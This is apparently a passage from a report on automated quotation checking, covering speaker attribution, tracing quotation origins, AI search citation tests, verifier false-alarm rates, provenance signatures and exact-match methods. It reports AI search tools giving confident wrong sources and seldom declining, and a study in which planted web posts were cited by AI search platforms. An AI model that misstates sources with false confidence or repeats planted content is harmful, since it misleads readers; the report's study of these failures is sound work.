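When the narrator uses a pronoun, the software has to identify "he" as the speaker and then determine who "he" is. In the Austen passage, Mr. Bingley is the last man mentioned before "said he", but the speaker is Mr. Bennet. When the narrator gives no speaker at all, readers work out who is speaking from what is said and whose turn it is. If the software gets one turn wrong, it can get the rest of the conversation wrong as well.

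A different problem arises when a speaker quotes someone else. MacArthur's West Point speech, for example, includes Santayana's line about the dead and the end of war. Software that answers "MacArthur" when asked about that line has correctly identified the speaker but not the writer. A verifier has to determine which of the two the claim is about.

Language models entered this field recently. *Who Said What* (Zhong, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2024) compared existing systems on English and Chinese texts. ChatGPT, given four worked examples, matched or beat specially trained systems on some of the texts. Later that year, Michel, Epure and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored about 12 points higher on the 22 novels than the best specially trained system of the time.

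Since these are famous books, Llama might have been remembering who says what instead of reading the passage. To test this, the researchers replaced the speaker's name in a passage with one that doesn't occur in the book. A model that relies on memory gives the original name instead of the new one. Llama was more accurate on novels where it gave the new name more often, but its accuracy was almost unrelated to how often it gave the original. The researchers also tested Llama on a novel published after its training data ended, and its accuracy was 97.9%. That novel seems to have been easy, since the older system scored 98.5% on it, but the result is still good evidence that Llama was reading the passages.

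The 94.5% comes from Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*. They trained a smaller language model, which doesn't generate text, for this one task. Earlier systems of this type took one quotation at a time, but theirs reads about 2,000 tokens and assigns all the quotations in them together. This helped most with pronouns, raising accuracy from 91.6% to 95.5%. The system is also more than a thousand times faster than Llama 3 8B, the only chatbot-style model in the comparison. The study doesn't show how it would compare with the best current models.

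The test was also easier than real use. The software had a complete list of the characters and their names, and the main scores left out minor characters. The researchers ran a more realistic test on the openings of 90 books, without that list. They scored how well the software grouped quotations by speaker, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The new system scored 77.5, against 68.1 for BookNLP, a widely used program. The new system's score rose to 81.3 when the researchers gave it hand-made labels showing which names and pronouns referred to the same person, so mistakes about names and pronouns explain only part of the shortfall.

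### Speakers in news articles

News is closer to what a quotation checker handles. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) tested 13 models on 43 news articles in which trained students at Santa Clara University had marked 645 statements that came from a source. The test covers sourcing in general. Only 43% of the statements contain a direct quotation, and the others include paraphrases and figures taken from reports. Each model had to find the statements and give details of each source, including its name and the text explaining why the reporter had used it.

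The models found between 62% and 84% of the statements and scored between 80% and 90% on naming the source. The name scores appear to cover only the statements that a model had found, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88% on names after finding just 62% of the statements. If so, multiplying each model's two scores shows that the models found and correctly attributed about 54% to 68% of all statements. The 80–90% range is more relevant to someone checking a single quotation, who already has the words and mainly needs the name. Software used to pull every quotation out of an article and check it is likely to miss some.

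Vincent and colleagues found that the models had little trouble with quotation marks and a plain "said", but did worse with indirect speech and unnamed speakers. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all missed a sentence that began "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests". They also all missed one in which a member of the University of Nebraska's governing board stressed that she was speaking for herself and not for the university. That omission could lead a checker to attribute her personal opinion to the university.

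Pronouns can cause the same kind of error in news as in fiction. One article in the test quotes Quinn Diaz of the advocacy group Equality Florida, whom it refers to as "they". A sentence that begins "Transgender people, they said, are being" reports what Diaz said, but software that took "they" to mean transgender people would attribute one person's words to a whole group. Anonymous sources are a harder problem, because a checker can confirm that the article contains the words but can't check them with a speaker whose name only the reporter knows.

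The models did worst at finding the text that explains why a source is in the story, with a top score of 56%. Some of this text is useful for checking. For example, one article attributed a complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "according to an email" to colleagues that The New York Times had viewed. GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all left out that explanation, although a checker could use it to identify the document to look for.

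The students' labels seem reliable. Two students annotated the same six articles separately, and their chance-corrected agreement on names was 0.98. The models are the weaker part of the evidence, because the newest was GPT-5, released in 2025, and the researchers ran all of them with reasoning off. Current models may do considerably better.

### Speakers in recordings

Software working from a recording has to determine who was talking as well as what they said. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) distinguishes conventional speech recognition, which determines the words, from diarization, which determines who spoke when. A typical diarization program finds the stretches that contain speech, computes a numerical profile of the voice in each one and groups similar profiles together. It gives each group a label such as "speaker 1", which a person or another program still has to match to a name.

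A transcript with speaker labels combines two outputs, the words and the times when each person spoke. The system described in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch of talk overlaps it most in time. This works well while one person is talking, but is less reliable when speakers change or talk over each other. A short interjection can end up in the middle of someone else's sentence.

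The usual measure of these mistakes is the diarization error rate. It is the total duration of speech the software missed, speech it detected when nobody was talking, and speech it assigned to the wrong speaker, divided by the duration of speech in the recording. In *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025), Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues tested five systems on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages. The best, the commercial service PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2% overall, with 6.6% for English and 14.3% for Spanish. Missed speech was the most common error, mainly because the software misjudged by a fraction of a second when someone started or stopped talking.

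For quotations, the important error is speech attributed to the wrong speaker. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports this error separately for eight systems. On clean meeting audio, it ranged from 4% to 12% of speech. In a meeting with 50 minutes of speech, that would put two to six minutes under the wrong person's name. Total error rates were higher, at 18% to 44%, but some of the systems only give times for individual words, so the pauses between words count as undetected speech.

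*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* proposes adding a language model to correct speaker labels based on the meaning of the conversation. This could fix many mistakes, such as an answer credited to the person who asked the question. But it could introduce errors when someone says something out of character, because the model might attribute the remark to the person who seems more likely to have said it. Listening to the recording is a safer way to check an important quotation.

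## Finding the original source

Once a quotation has been attributed to someone, the checker still needs a record of that person using the words. To find one, the checker traces the quotation back through web pages, newspapers and books to the speaker or someone who was there. Language models with web access can do much of this work. The best measurements of how well they do it mostly involve references to scholarly papers, which are easier to check than quotations because a paper has a fixed title and usually a database entry.

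### A search from start to finish

Quote Investigator is a website by a computer scientist who writes as Garson O'Toole. He publishes the evidence behind each verdict, so readers can retrace his searches. According to the site's *About* page, investigating a single quotation can take many hours, and O'Toole has more than 4,000 partial investigations on file.

Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2010) traces a line wrongly attributed to Einstein to William Bruce Cameron. The first half of the line is "not everything that counts can be counted", and the second is "not everything that can be counted counts".

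A search begins with a short, exact phrase. Cameron's 1963 book has the two halves of the sentence in the opposite order from the version usually credited to Einstein, so an exact search for that whole version would miss the book. A search for "everything that counts can be counted" would find the book but miss two earlier articles in which Cameron used only the other half. The checker therefore needs to search for each half separately.

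The next step is to collect the occurrences and put them in order of date. These are the main ones O'Toole found:

| Year | Where the line appears | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Article by Cameron (one half only) | Nobody; Cameron writes it as his own |
| 1963 | Cameron's textbook *Informal Sociology* | Nobody; Cameron writes it as his own |
| 1966 | Article by Hilliard Jason in JAMA, an American medical journal | Dr. Stephen Ross |
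| 1967 | Article by Lord Platt in the British Medical Journal | Ross |
| 1968 | British Medical Journal, recalling a speech by Platt | Platt |
| 1986 | Business book by Charles Garfield | Sir George Pickering, though Einstein chalked it on his blackboard |
| 1991 | Newspaper column | Einstein, who wrote it on a blackboard |

The dates alone weaken the Einstein attribution. He died in 1955, eight years before the earliest full version of the line O'Toole could find and 31 years before anyone connected him with it. Garfield's book doesn't claim that Einstein made up the line. The 1991 column tells the same blackboard story but leaves out Pickering, which makes Einstein look like the author.

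After sorting the occurrences, the checker traces each one to its writer's source. Cowell likewise advises Google Books users who find a scholar quoting the words to follow the citation to the original letter, diary or speech. Here the 1968 item leads to Platt, who cites Jason. Jason credits Ross, but there is no known record of Ross using the words. Garfield gives no reference for the blackboard.

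The search can stop at a primary record, one made by the speaker or a witness, such as Cameron's textbook. O'Toole notes how he verified each item. For the textbook, he lists a partial view on Google Books and a paper copy from the fifth printing, dated January 1967, three months after Jason's article. If someone had added the sentence in a later printing, Ross might have come first. An addition like that is unlikely, because a new printing normally reproduces the old text and Cameron had published half the line in 1957, but a checker could not consider the possibility without O'Toole's note.

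Some sayings have no single original. Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that "Falsehood flies, and the Truth comes limping after it". Quote Investigator shows that other writers reworked the idea for the next two centuries. By 1820 there was a version in which truth pulls her boots on, and in 1919 a trade magazine credited a version to Mark Twain, who had died nine years earlier. A checker can conclude that there is no good evidence that Twain said it without settling who wrote the modern wording.

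### Copies that look like confirmation

Someone who searched only medical journals for Cameron's line would find both JAMA and the British Medical Journal crediting Stephen Ross. These count as one source because Platt got the attribution from Jason, even though it looks like two respected journals agree.

Counting copies as independent reports can make a checker far too confident. Suppose a checker thinks it equally likely that Ross did or didn't coin the line, and that a writer with independent knowledge is three times as likely to credit him if he did as if he didn't. One article raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second, independent article would raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%, but a copy of the first would leave them unchanged. Given ten articles, nine of them copied from the first, the probability would still be 75%, but a checker who took all ten as independent would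 arrive at odds of 59,049 to 1.

Scholarly references spread by copying too. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. Sixteen of those papers cite the well-known paper AugMix under the same wrong title. The researchers traced the error to a probable source, the "cite" button on the website OpenReview, which returned the wrong title. They also found a hardware security paper that seems to exist only as a reference. The same group of researchers keeps citing it, but the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the paper isn't in the journal's archives. It may be an internal document, but a search engine that counted citations would treat it as an established work.

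Shared mistakes are a good sign of copying, since independent writers rarely make the same one. Shared unusual wording can also be a sign. Jason and Platt both have "not everything we count, counts", apart from a comma, while Cameron has "can be counted". Even without Platt's citation, a checker could suspect that the two medical articles had a common source.

AI search tools make it easier to plant a source. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested ten harmless invented topics, such as nonexistent products and places. The researchers published one post about each on three public websites, then put three questions per topic to ten AI search platforms every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted page, though results varied by platform and DeepSeek never cited one. The planted posts had an advantage because nothing else on the web covered the same subjects.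 Invented quotations have the same advantage, since any page that contains the exact words is probably a copy of the fake.

A model that counts every page as a separate source will make attribution errors worse. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that duplicated news can fool language models acting as judges. It is safer to group pages that share wording or cite each other, and to count each group once.

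### Records that a search can't reach

The original may also be somewhere the checker can't look. In September 2010, Garson O'Toole was tracing a line usually credited to the novelist William Gibson, "The future is already here, it's just unevenly distributed". The earliest attribution to Gibson he had found was from September 1995. In *Modern Proverb*, on a mailing list for language researchers, Shapiro (2010) cited a newspaper from June 1995 that credited the line to Doug Kalish. He then found a San Francisco Examiner article from April 1992 that credited a version of it to Gibson. O'Toole replied that he couldn't find either newspaper in the databases available to him.

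A checker who stopped at the June 1995 newspaper might have concluded that the line wasn't Gibson's. The article that restored the credit to him was already eighteen years old, but it was in a database that one expert could search and another couldn't. AI tools have the same problem when sources are behind paywalls, in unscanned paper records, or on the sites of publishers who block AI companies' web crawlers.

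Dead links are harder to interpret, because the website may have changed since the link was cited, or a language model may have invented the address. A checker can look for a saved copy in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine. A saved copy shows that the page existed, but the lack of one doesn't show that the address was invented, because no archive saves everything.

### How well AI tools find a source

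In *CiteME* (Press and colleagues, 2024), an early test of source-finding, models read excerpts from machine learning papers and had to identify the one other paper that each excerpt referred to. Models working from memory got 4% to 19% right, a system built on GPT-4o that could search for and read papers got 35%, and people got about 70%. These models are now long out of date, and the excerpts described a paper's findings or methods instead of quoting it.

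CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test much closer to checking quotations, run by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in February 2025. The researchers gave eight AI search tools exact excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts whose original appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

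The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. Google could find all of these articles, so missing records don't explain most of the failures. Some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, but that didn't explain the pattern well either. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, yet Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

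The tools seldom declined to answer, which would be a serious failure in a verifier. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined. Another such failure was that the paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more wrong answers than their free equivalents because they declined less often, although they also gave more correct ones.

The tools also cited copies instead of originals. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of Texas Tribune articles for three of the ten excerpts from that publisher, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, possibly because USA Today had blocked its crawler. A republished copy may be enough to confirm the wording, but it is a poor guide to provenance because its date and publisher can differ from the original's. Links were often useless. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

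Each query ran only once, and all eight tools have since changed a lot. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with current systems. The closest recent test is *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). For two weeks in February 2026, its researchers asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day about that day's BBC reporting. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%.

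Those scores show that chatbots can now find and read fresh news, which many of the 2025 tools couldn't do reliably. But choosing the right answer from a list is easier than identifying an article, and a chatbot can get the fact right by reading any outlet that carried the story. Accuracy also dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. That matters for quotations because a question like "Where did Einstein write this?" has a false premise if Einstein didn't write it.

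When models answer without searching the web, they rarely name a source that readers could trace. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) asked four models about 2,267 Canadian news events with web search turned off. Of the answers that showed some knowledge of the event, 92% named no source.

### What to do with an empty search

A verifier that searches and finds nothing must either reject the quotation or abstain. That choice depends on how likely the search was to succeed, as the earlier formula for an empty search showed, and on how the verifier combines several searches.

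Suppose a verifier uses three databases, each containing 70% of genuine quotations, and their gaps are independent. If the verifier rejects a quotation whenever any database lacks it, it will wrongly reject 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of genuine quotations. If it rejects a quotation only when all three lack it, it will wrongly reject 0.3³, or 2.7%. In practice the gaps overlap, because an unpublished letter is likely to be missing from all three, so the true figure would be higher than 2.7%, but the choice of rule would still make a large difference.

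*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models could judge the validity of 2,526 scholarly references, some genuine and some with one of 14 kinds of error. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the bad references, but its false alarm rate more than tripled, to 43%. Models with lookup tools tended to reject a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match, although real papers are often missing from individual databases.

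The researchers recommend rejecting a reference only if it is missing from every source or if a record contradicts it. If just one source lacks it, the verifier should abstain or pass it to a person. With quotations, even absence from every database may not justify a rejection. A good "not found" verdict would list the phrases and collections searched, so that someone with access to another archive could continue. Rejecting a quotation should require more definite evidence, such as a complete text of the cited speech without the words, or an earlier record that attributes them to someone else.

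People have to do this follow-up work, and it can take a long time. In the *GHOSTCITE* study, a program flagged 2,530 references that it couldn't match to a real title, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand. They found that 51.4% were valid, 19.4% pointed to things like websites and blogs, and only 29.2% were invalid.

### When a verifier is good enough to use

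Xu and colleagues also tried using language models for this work. They gave 13 models, with web search enabled, 100 references, of which 50 were valid and 50 invalid. The models' average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Only ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, did better than chance, with 56% accuracy and a kappa of just 0.12. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones, so its recall is 100% (50/50) and its precision is 53% (50/94). The researchers label the 50/50 figure "precision", but it is recall. A program that rejected every reference would have the same recall and a precision of 50%.

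A score of 38% is too low to be the result of guessing. The references may have been misleading, because a real paper that databases list badly can look invented and a fake can be a slight variation on a famous title. The web search may also not have worked properly, since the researchers turned it on through a third-party service that may not have activated each company's full tools. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to current ones, but it does show that a model with web search available can still give bad verdicts.

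The newer models in *HALLMARK* did much better on its references. The table gives results for some of these models. The last column shows what share of their rejections would be right if 2% of references were bad, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions.

| Verifier | Bad references caught | Valid references rejected | Rejections that are right at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
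| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

In a batch of 1,000 references with 20 bad ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 and wrongly reject about 158, and someone would have to check all 176. The researchers conclude that whether a verifier is fit to use depends largely on its false alarm rate, because that rate determines how much work is left for people. They add that each rejection is an accusation against a named author, so they want a person to review it before anyone acts on it.

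The combination in the last row does much better. A conventional program settles the clear cases by looking them up, and the language model handles only the ones it can't decide. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, and they treat its score as an upper limit.

Quotations written by AI may be false more often than conference references. If 13% of them were false, as in the BBC's 2025 sample, 59% of the rejections by a verifier with Gemini's error rates would be correct, instead of 16%. The verifier would still miss more than half of the false quotations. An editor with time to check every rejection might prefer Claude's error rates, even though a larger share of Claude's rejections would be wrong.

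These error rates aren't stable, however. Changing the wording of the instructions moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. False alarms were also more common for recent papers. GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of valid papers from 2021–2023 but 76% of those from 2024–2025, many of which were too new to be in its training data. A verifier that rejects whatever it doesn't recognize would be especially unreliable on recent statements, such as a speech given last week.

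### Giving the model the evidence

If searching is the weak point, one remedy is to find the evidence in advance. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a test of this by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues. They asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the fact-checking site PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The test covered factual claims in general, not only quotations.

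The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. Without outside sources, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models somewhat, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages. The researchers also built a collection of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave each model the most relevant ones. The best set-up reached 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

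This is a large gain, but the summaries came from the articles in which PolitiFact had already judged the claims. The models mainly had to find the right article and apply its conclusion. Looking up earlier findings is useful for false quotations that people keep repeating. A verifier with access to Quote Investigator's articles could tell thousands of people that Einstein probably didn't say the line about counting. It wouldn't help with a quotation that a chatbot has just made up, because nobody has investigated it yet.

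### When the source is a recording

Even a recording, which seems like the best possible primary record of spoken words, can be fake, because software can now imitate a particular person's voice convincingly. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a synthetic version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A transcript of the call could match the recording word for word and still attribute to Biden words he never said.

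Signed origin records are meant to make files easier to trace. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Under this standard, a camera, recorder or editing program calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the time and any edits, then signs the record with a secret key. Other people can check the signature with the matching public key, then recalculate the hash and compare it with the stored one. If both checks succeed, the file hasn't changed since it was signed. A certificate links the key to a company or a type of device.

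An origin record doesn't identify the speaker. If a New Hampshire voter had recorded the fake call on a device that signs audio, the recording would have had a valid origin record, because the device did pick up that sound. An editor can also cut a sentence so that it means something else and sign the result. The record may list the cut, but it doesn't have to include what the editor removed.

The signing itself can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the camera could put a valid signature on an image it hadn't taken.

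A signature is most useful when the checker has reason to trust the signer. If a broadcaster films a speech and signs the file, a checker can confirm that a clip online is the broadcaster's version and not an altered copy. The checker must still trust the broadcaster about who was speaking and whether the event took place.

A missing record proves very little. Older recordings don't have one, many devices still don't create them, and websites often remove them when users upload a file. Some AI tools attach a record stating that the audio or video is synthetic. Such a record is good evidence of a fake, but a forger can remove it or use a tool that never adds one. If a recording is unsigned, the checker has to find out who published it first, look for other recordings of the same event, and ask the speaker or people who were in the room.

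## Comparing the quoted words with the record

Once a checker has found the source, ordinary software can test whether the quoted words appear in it, without using a language model. It always gives the same result for the same two texts. The hard part is deciding which differences matter, because omitting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while omitting many may not change it.

### How the comparison works

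The program first normalises both texts, removing differences that shouldn't count. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI answers to medical questions, uses a typical set of rules. Its program puts everything in lower case, turns curly quotation marks and long dashes into plain ones, reduces each run of spaces to one, and strips out bullets, table markup and reference numbers. Someone checking older books would add rules for spelling, so that "honour" matches "honor", and for words a printer split across two lines. Each rule discards some information. For instance, a plain-text comparison can't detect the italics Keynes put on "In the long run".

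The program then searches the source for the whole quotation as a single string. If it finds no match, it looks for the closest passage and counts the differences.

The usual count is the edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the quotation and the first j words of the source passage. Then

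D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c },

where c is 0 if word i of the quotation matches word j of the passage and 1 if it doesn't. The program fills in a table of these values, starting from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. To find the closest passage in a long document, it sets D(0, j) to 0 for every j instead, so that the passage can begin anywhere, and takes the smallest value in the last row.

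A long quotation has more room for errors than a short one, so checkers usually divide by length:

normalised edit distance = edits / number of words in the longer text.

A result of 0 means that the texts are identical, and 1 means that every word differs.

The choice of tolerance can greatly change the result. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Llama 2 70B had a chance of less than 0.1% of reproducing one passage of *Orlando* exactly, but a 41% chance of producing it with at most five edits. That study is about whether models memorise books, and a near copy is good evidence that they do. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which has the same aim, treats strict equality as too demanding for passages of thousands of tokens, but requires a match to be long enough to rule out coincidence. Quotation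 checkers also need a minimum length, since a phrase of three or four common words can turn up almost anywhere, but they can't allow small edits as freely as these studies do.

### One word in eleven

In an invented example, a minister says, "We will not raise taxes on working families in this parliament." The table compares that sentence with four ways of quoting it. For the last row, the minister also adds a 14-word aside after "families": "and I have said this in every town I have visited since the spring".

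| Quotation | Word edits | Normalised distance | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will raise taxes on working families in this parliament" | 1 | 1/11 = 9% | Reverses it |
| "We won't raise taxes on working families in this parliament" | 2 | 2/11 = 18% | None |
| "We will not raise taxes … in this parliament" | 3 | 3/11 = 27% | Extends the promise to everyone |
| "We will not raise taxes on working families … in this parliament" | 14 | 14/25 = 56% | None |

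A verifier that passed everything below 10% would pass the reversed promise and reject the other three versions. Raising the limit wouldn't help, because any limit high enough to pass "won't" would also pass the reversal. The program could flag any change to words such as "not", "never" and "only" for a person to check. That would catch the first version, but not the third, where the missing words are "on working families". Showing the reader the edits is more useful than reporting a score.

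An exact match shows that the quoted words appear in the same order in one copy of a document, after normalisation under stated rules. That copy may still differ from the original, or the speaker may have been reading out an opponent's words to attack them. If the match fails, it shows only that the texts differ.

### When an alteration counts

American courts have had to decide which differences between a quotation and the record matter. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the journalist Janet Malcolm for libel over an article that quoted him at length. The interview tapes ran to more than 40 hours, but none of the six disputed passages appeared on them in the same form. Masson argued that a quotation is false if the writer knowingly changes anything beyond grammar and syntax.

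The Court rejected that rule and held that a deliberate alteration doesn't amount to knowing falsity unless it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Reporters have to turn speech into print, supply the punctuation and make rambling remarks intelligible, and the justices could think of no way to distinguish those edits from other changes except by their effect on meaning. They also rejected a looser test from the court below, which had protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the person said. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own, so a writer who uses them can't defend the wording as an interpretation.

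By this standard, five of the six passages differed materially from the tapes. In one, Masson calls himself "an intellectual gigolo", while on tape he says he was "much too junior" for important analysts to be caught dead with. In the remaining passage, he says he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better", while on tape he says he "just liked it". The Court thought this difference immaterial, even though the two phrases share only the word "it".

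The problem in another passage was a cut. Kurt Eissler, the head of the Sigmund Freud Archives, had dismissed Masson and wanted him to keep quiet about it. On tape, Masson recalls Eissler saying that silence was the honourable thing, that it would save face, and that the archives might bring him back in a few years. Masson then says, "Well, he had the wrong man." Malcolm left out about 35 words, including the suggestion that he might return, and didn't mark the gap. In her version, Masson seems to be scorning an appeal to his honour. A program that checked each sentence separately would still find "Well, he had the wrong man" on the tape, word for word.

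*Masson* sets a libel rule for public figures, who must also prove that the writer knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. An editor can reasonably demand more accuracy than libel law does. The case also shows how hard it is to settle a dispute when the record is incomplete. Malcolm said that she had not taped some of the conversations, and that she had typed up her notes and thrown away the originals. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found that some of the statements were false and one was defamatory, but that she had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires.

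The rule suggests that a verifier can use software to find the differences, but needs a person or a language model to judge which of them change the meaning.

### Cuts, speech, translations and editions

Ellipses need their own matching rule. The program by Zhang, Chen and colleagues splits a quotation at each ellipsis and checks that the fragments appear in the source in the same order. It ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. For example, the quotation "My government will … raise taxes on working families" would pass even if the missing word were "not". The fragments could also come from opposite ends of a book. A better verifier would therefore print the omitted text, or at least its length, next to the verdict.

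Writers tidy most of the speech they publish. Malcolm left out the false start in "What have I, what have I done?", which is on Masson's tape, and few readers would object. A program can allow for this by deleting repeated words and sounds such as "um" before comparing the two texts. But in the same exchange "You fired me" became "You're firing me", a change that a rule about hesitations would not cover.

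Automatic transcripts add errors of their own. If a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong, independently of one another, a verifier that requires an exact match will reject 43% of accurate 11-word quotations. A verifier can also accept a misquotation, which is harder to notice. "Can" and "can't" sound alike, so a recogniser may confuse them. If a reporter copied the sentence from the same faulty transcript that the verifier consults, the two will match, and only the recording would show the error.

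Two good translations of one sentence can have few words in common, so a checker may be unable to match a translated quotation word for word. It has to find the text in the original language and compare the meanings. Translating the quotation back produces a third wording and can make an accurate translation look like a misquotation. Translation can also hide errors. If Gemini's misquotation of Radio France were translated into English, the change of tense would still show, as "it's not" for "it wasn't", but the restored "ne" would not. If the quotation comes from a published translation, the checker can match it exactly against that book, and the verdict should then name the translator.

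Editions and web pages change, so a quotation can be exact in one version and wrong in the next. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2025) reports that a passage from Wikipedia matched a stored copy of Wikipedia by only 94%, and attributes the shortfall to text processing and possible differences between versions. Before rejecting a quotation from a news article, a checker should look for an archived copy from the day the article appeared.

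### Making quotations exact by construction

It would be simpler if AI systems couldn't misquote, but few researchers have worked directly on preventing it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on getting language models to produce text with evidence. Three-quarters aimed to produce citations and 13% quotations, although a quotation shows the reader the supporting words straight away.

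A model asked to copy carefully can still make mistakes, even when the text is in front of it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, gave three small models documents and asked them to reproduce specific passages exactly. The models succeeded 52% of the time on average, including 62% for scientific articles and 14% for legal contracts. Sometimes a model changed a character, such as a capital P in a random key. Other times it copied past the end of the passage or stopped a sentence early.

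Some of these failures have more to do with the task's other requirements than with copying, since the models also had to choose the right clause and put the answer in a set format. Training on the task raised the average to 91%. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, got only 56% of the contract passages right.

CopyGen, the proposed remedy, starts when the model's latest words match a passage in the source. It proposes copying the next stretch of the passage, then compares the model's score for each source token with its score for the best alternative. After a small learned correction, it stops copying at the first token whose score is too low by comparison. CopyGen raised the average from 52% to 70% for the untrained models and from 91% to 95% for the trained ones. It doesn't guarantee accurate copying, because the model can still start or stop in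 the wrong place.

Guaranteeing that a quotation is exact requires software that restricts the model to the source's wording. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, DeepMind's GopherCite. It wrote a claim, a document's title and a quotation, marking the start of each with special symbols. Inside the quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued a passage of that document. Without this constraint, the trained model's quotations were exact about 75% of the time.

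Human raters judged whether GopherCite's answers were plausible and whether the quotation supported them. The best versions met both conditions for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions it was least confident about, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

On questions designed to invite popular misconceptions, 59% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation was exact and came from a real page about the drink. These results are from 2022, but a current system that quotes exactly could still make this kind of mistake if it took a slogan or a joke literally.

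A simpler design has the model select a passage and leaves the copying to a conventional program. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for more than 114,000 papers on language technology. It answers questions only with passages from the papers, so the model cannot reword them, but it must still choose which passage to show. The researchers marked the most relevant words in 100 pairs, each a question and a text excerpt, and their best model's selections reached an F1 of 54% against those labels. The labels are partly subjective, because an annotator might mark one sentence of a long passage or most of it. The system also quotes from text extracted from PDF files, with placeholders for the figures and some of the formulas, so an exact copy of the stored text can still differ from the printed page.

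Zhang, Marone and colleagues instead tried to get a model to reproduce exact wording from memory. They generated several answers to each question and measured the share of each answer's 25-character sequences that also occur in Wikipedia. They then paired answers of similar length and trained the model to give the one with more matching text.

For Llama 2 7B, the share rose from 35% to 55% when the model answered questions and from 26% to 59% when it continued a piece of text, a relative gain of 130%. The model also gave more truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions. A program can highlight the matching passages, so the reader has less to check.

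This approach makes the text more likely to match a trusted source, but does not guarantee that any particular sentence will. Many short matches can also score as high as a few long ones. If the stored text were only the minister's sentence about taxes, the version without "not" would still score 79%, because 27 of its 34 sequences of 25 characters occur in the original.

### Exact quotations in medical answers

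The medical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues is the fullest test of exact quotation. It covers claims about treatment rather than who said what, but it separately measures whether a quotation is exact and whether it is enough to support the claim.

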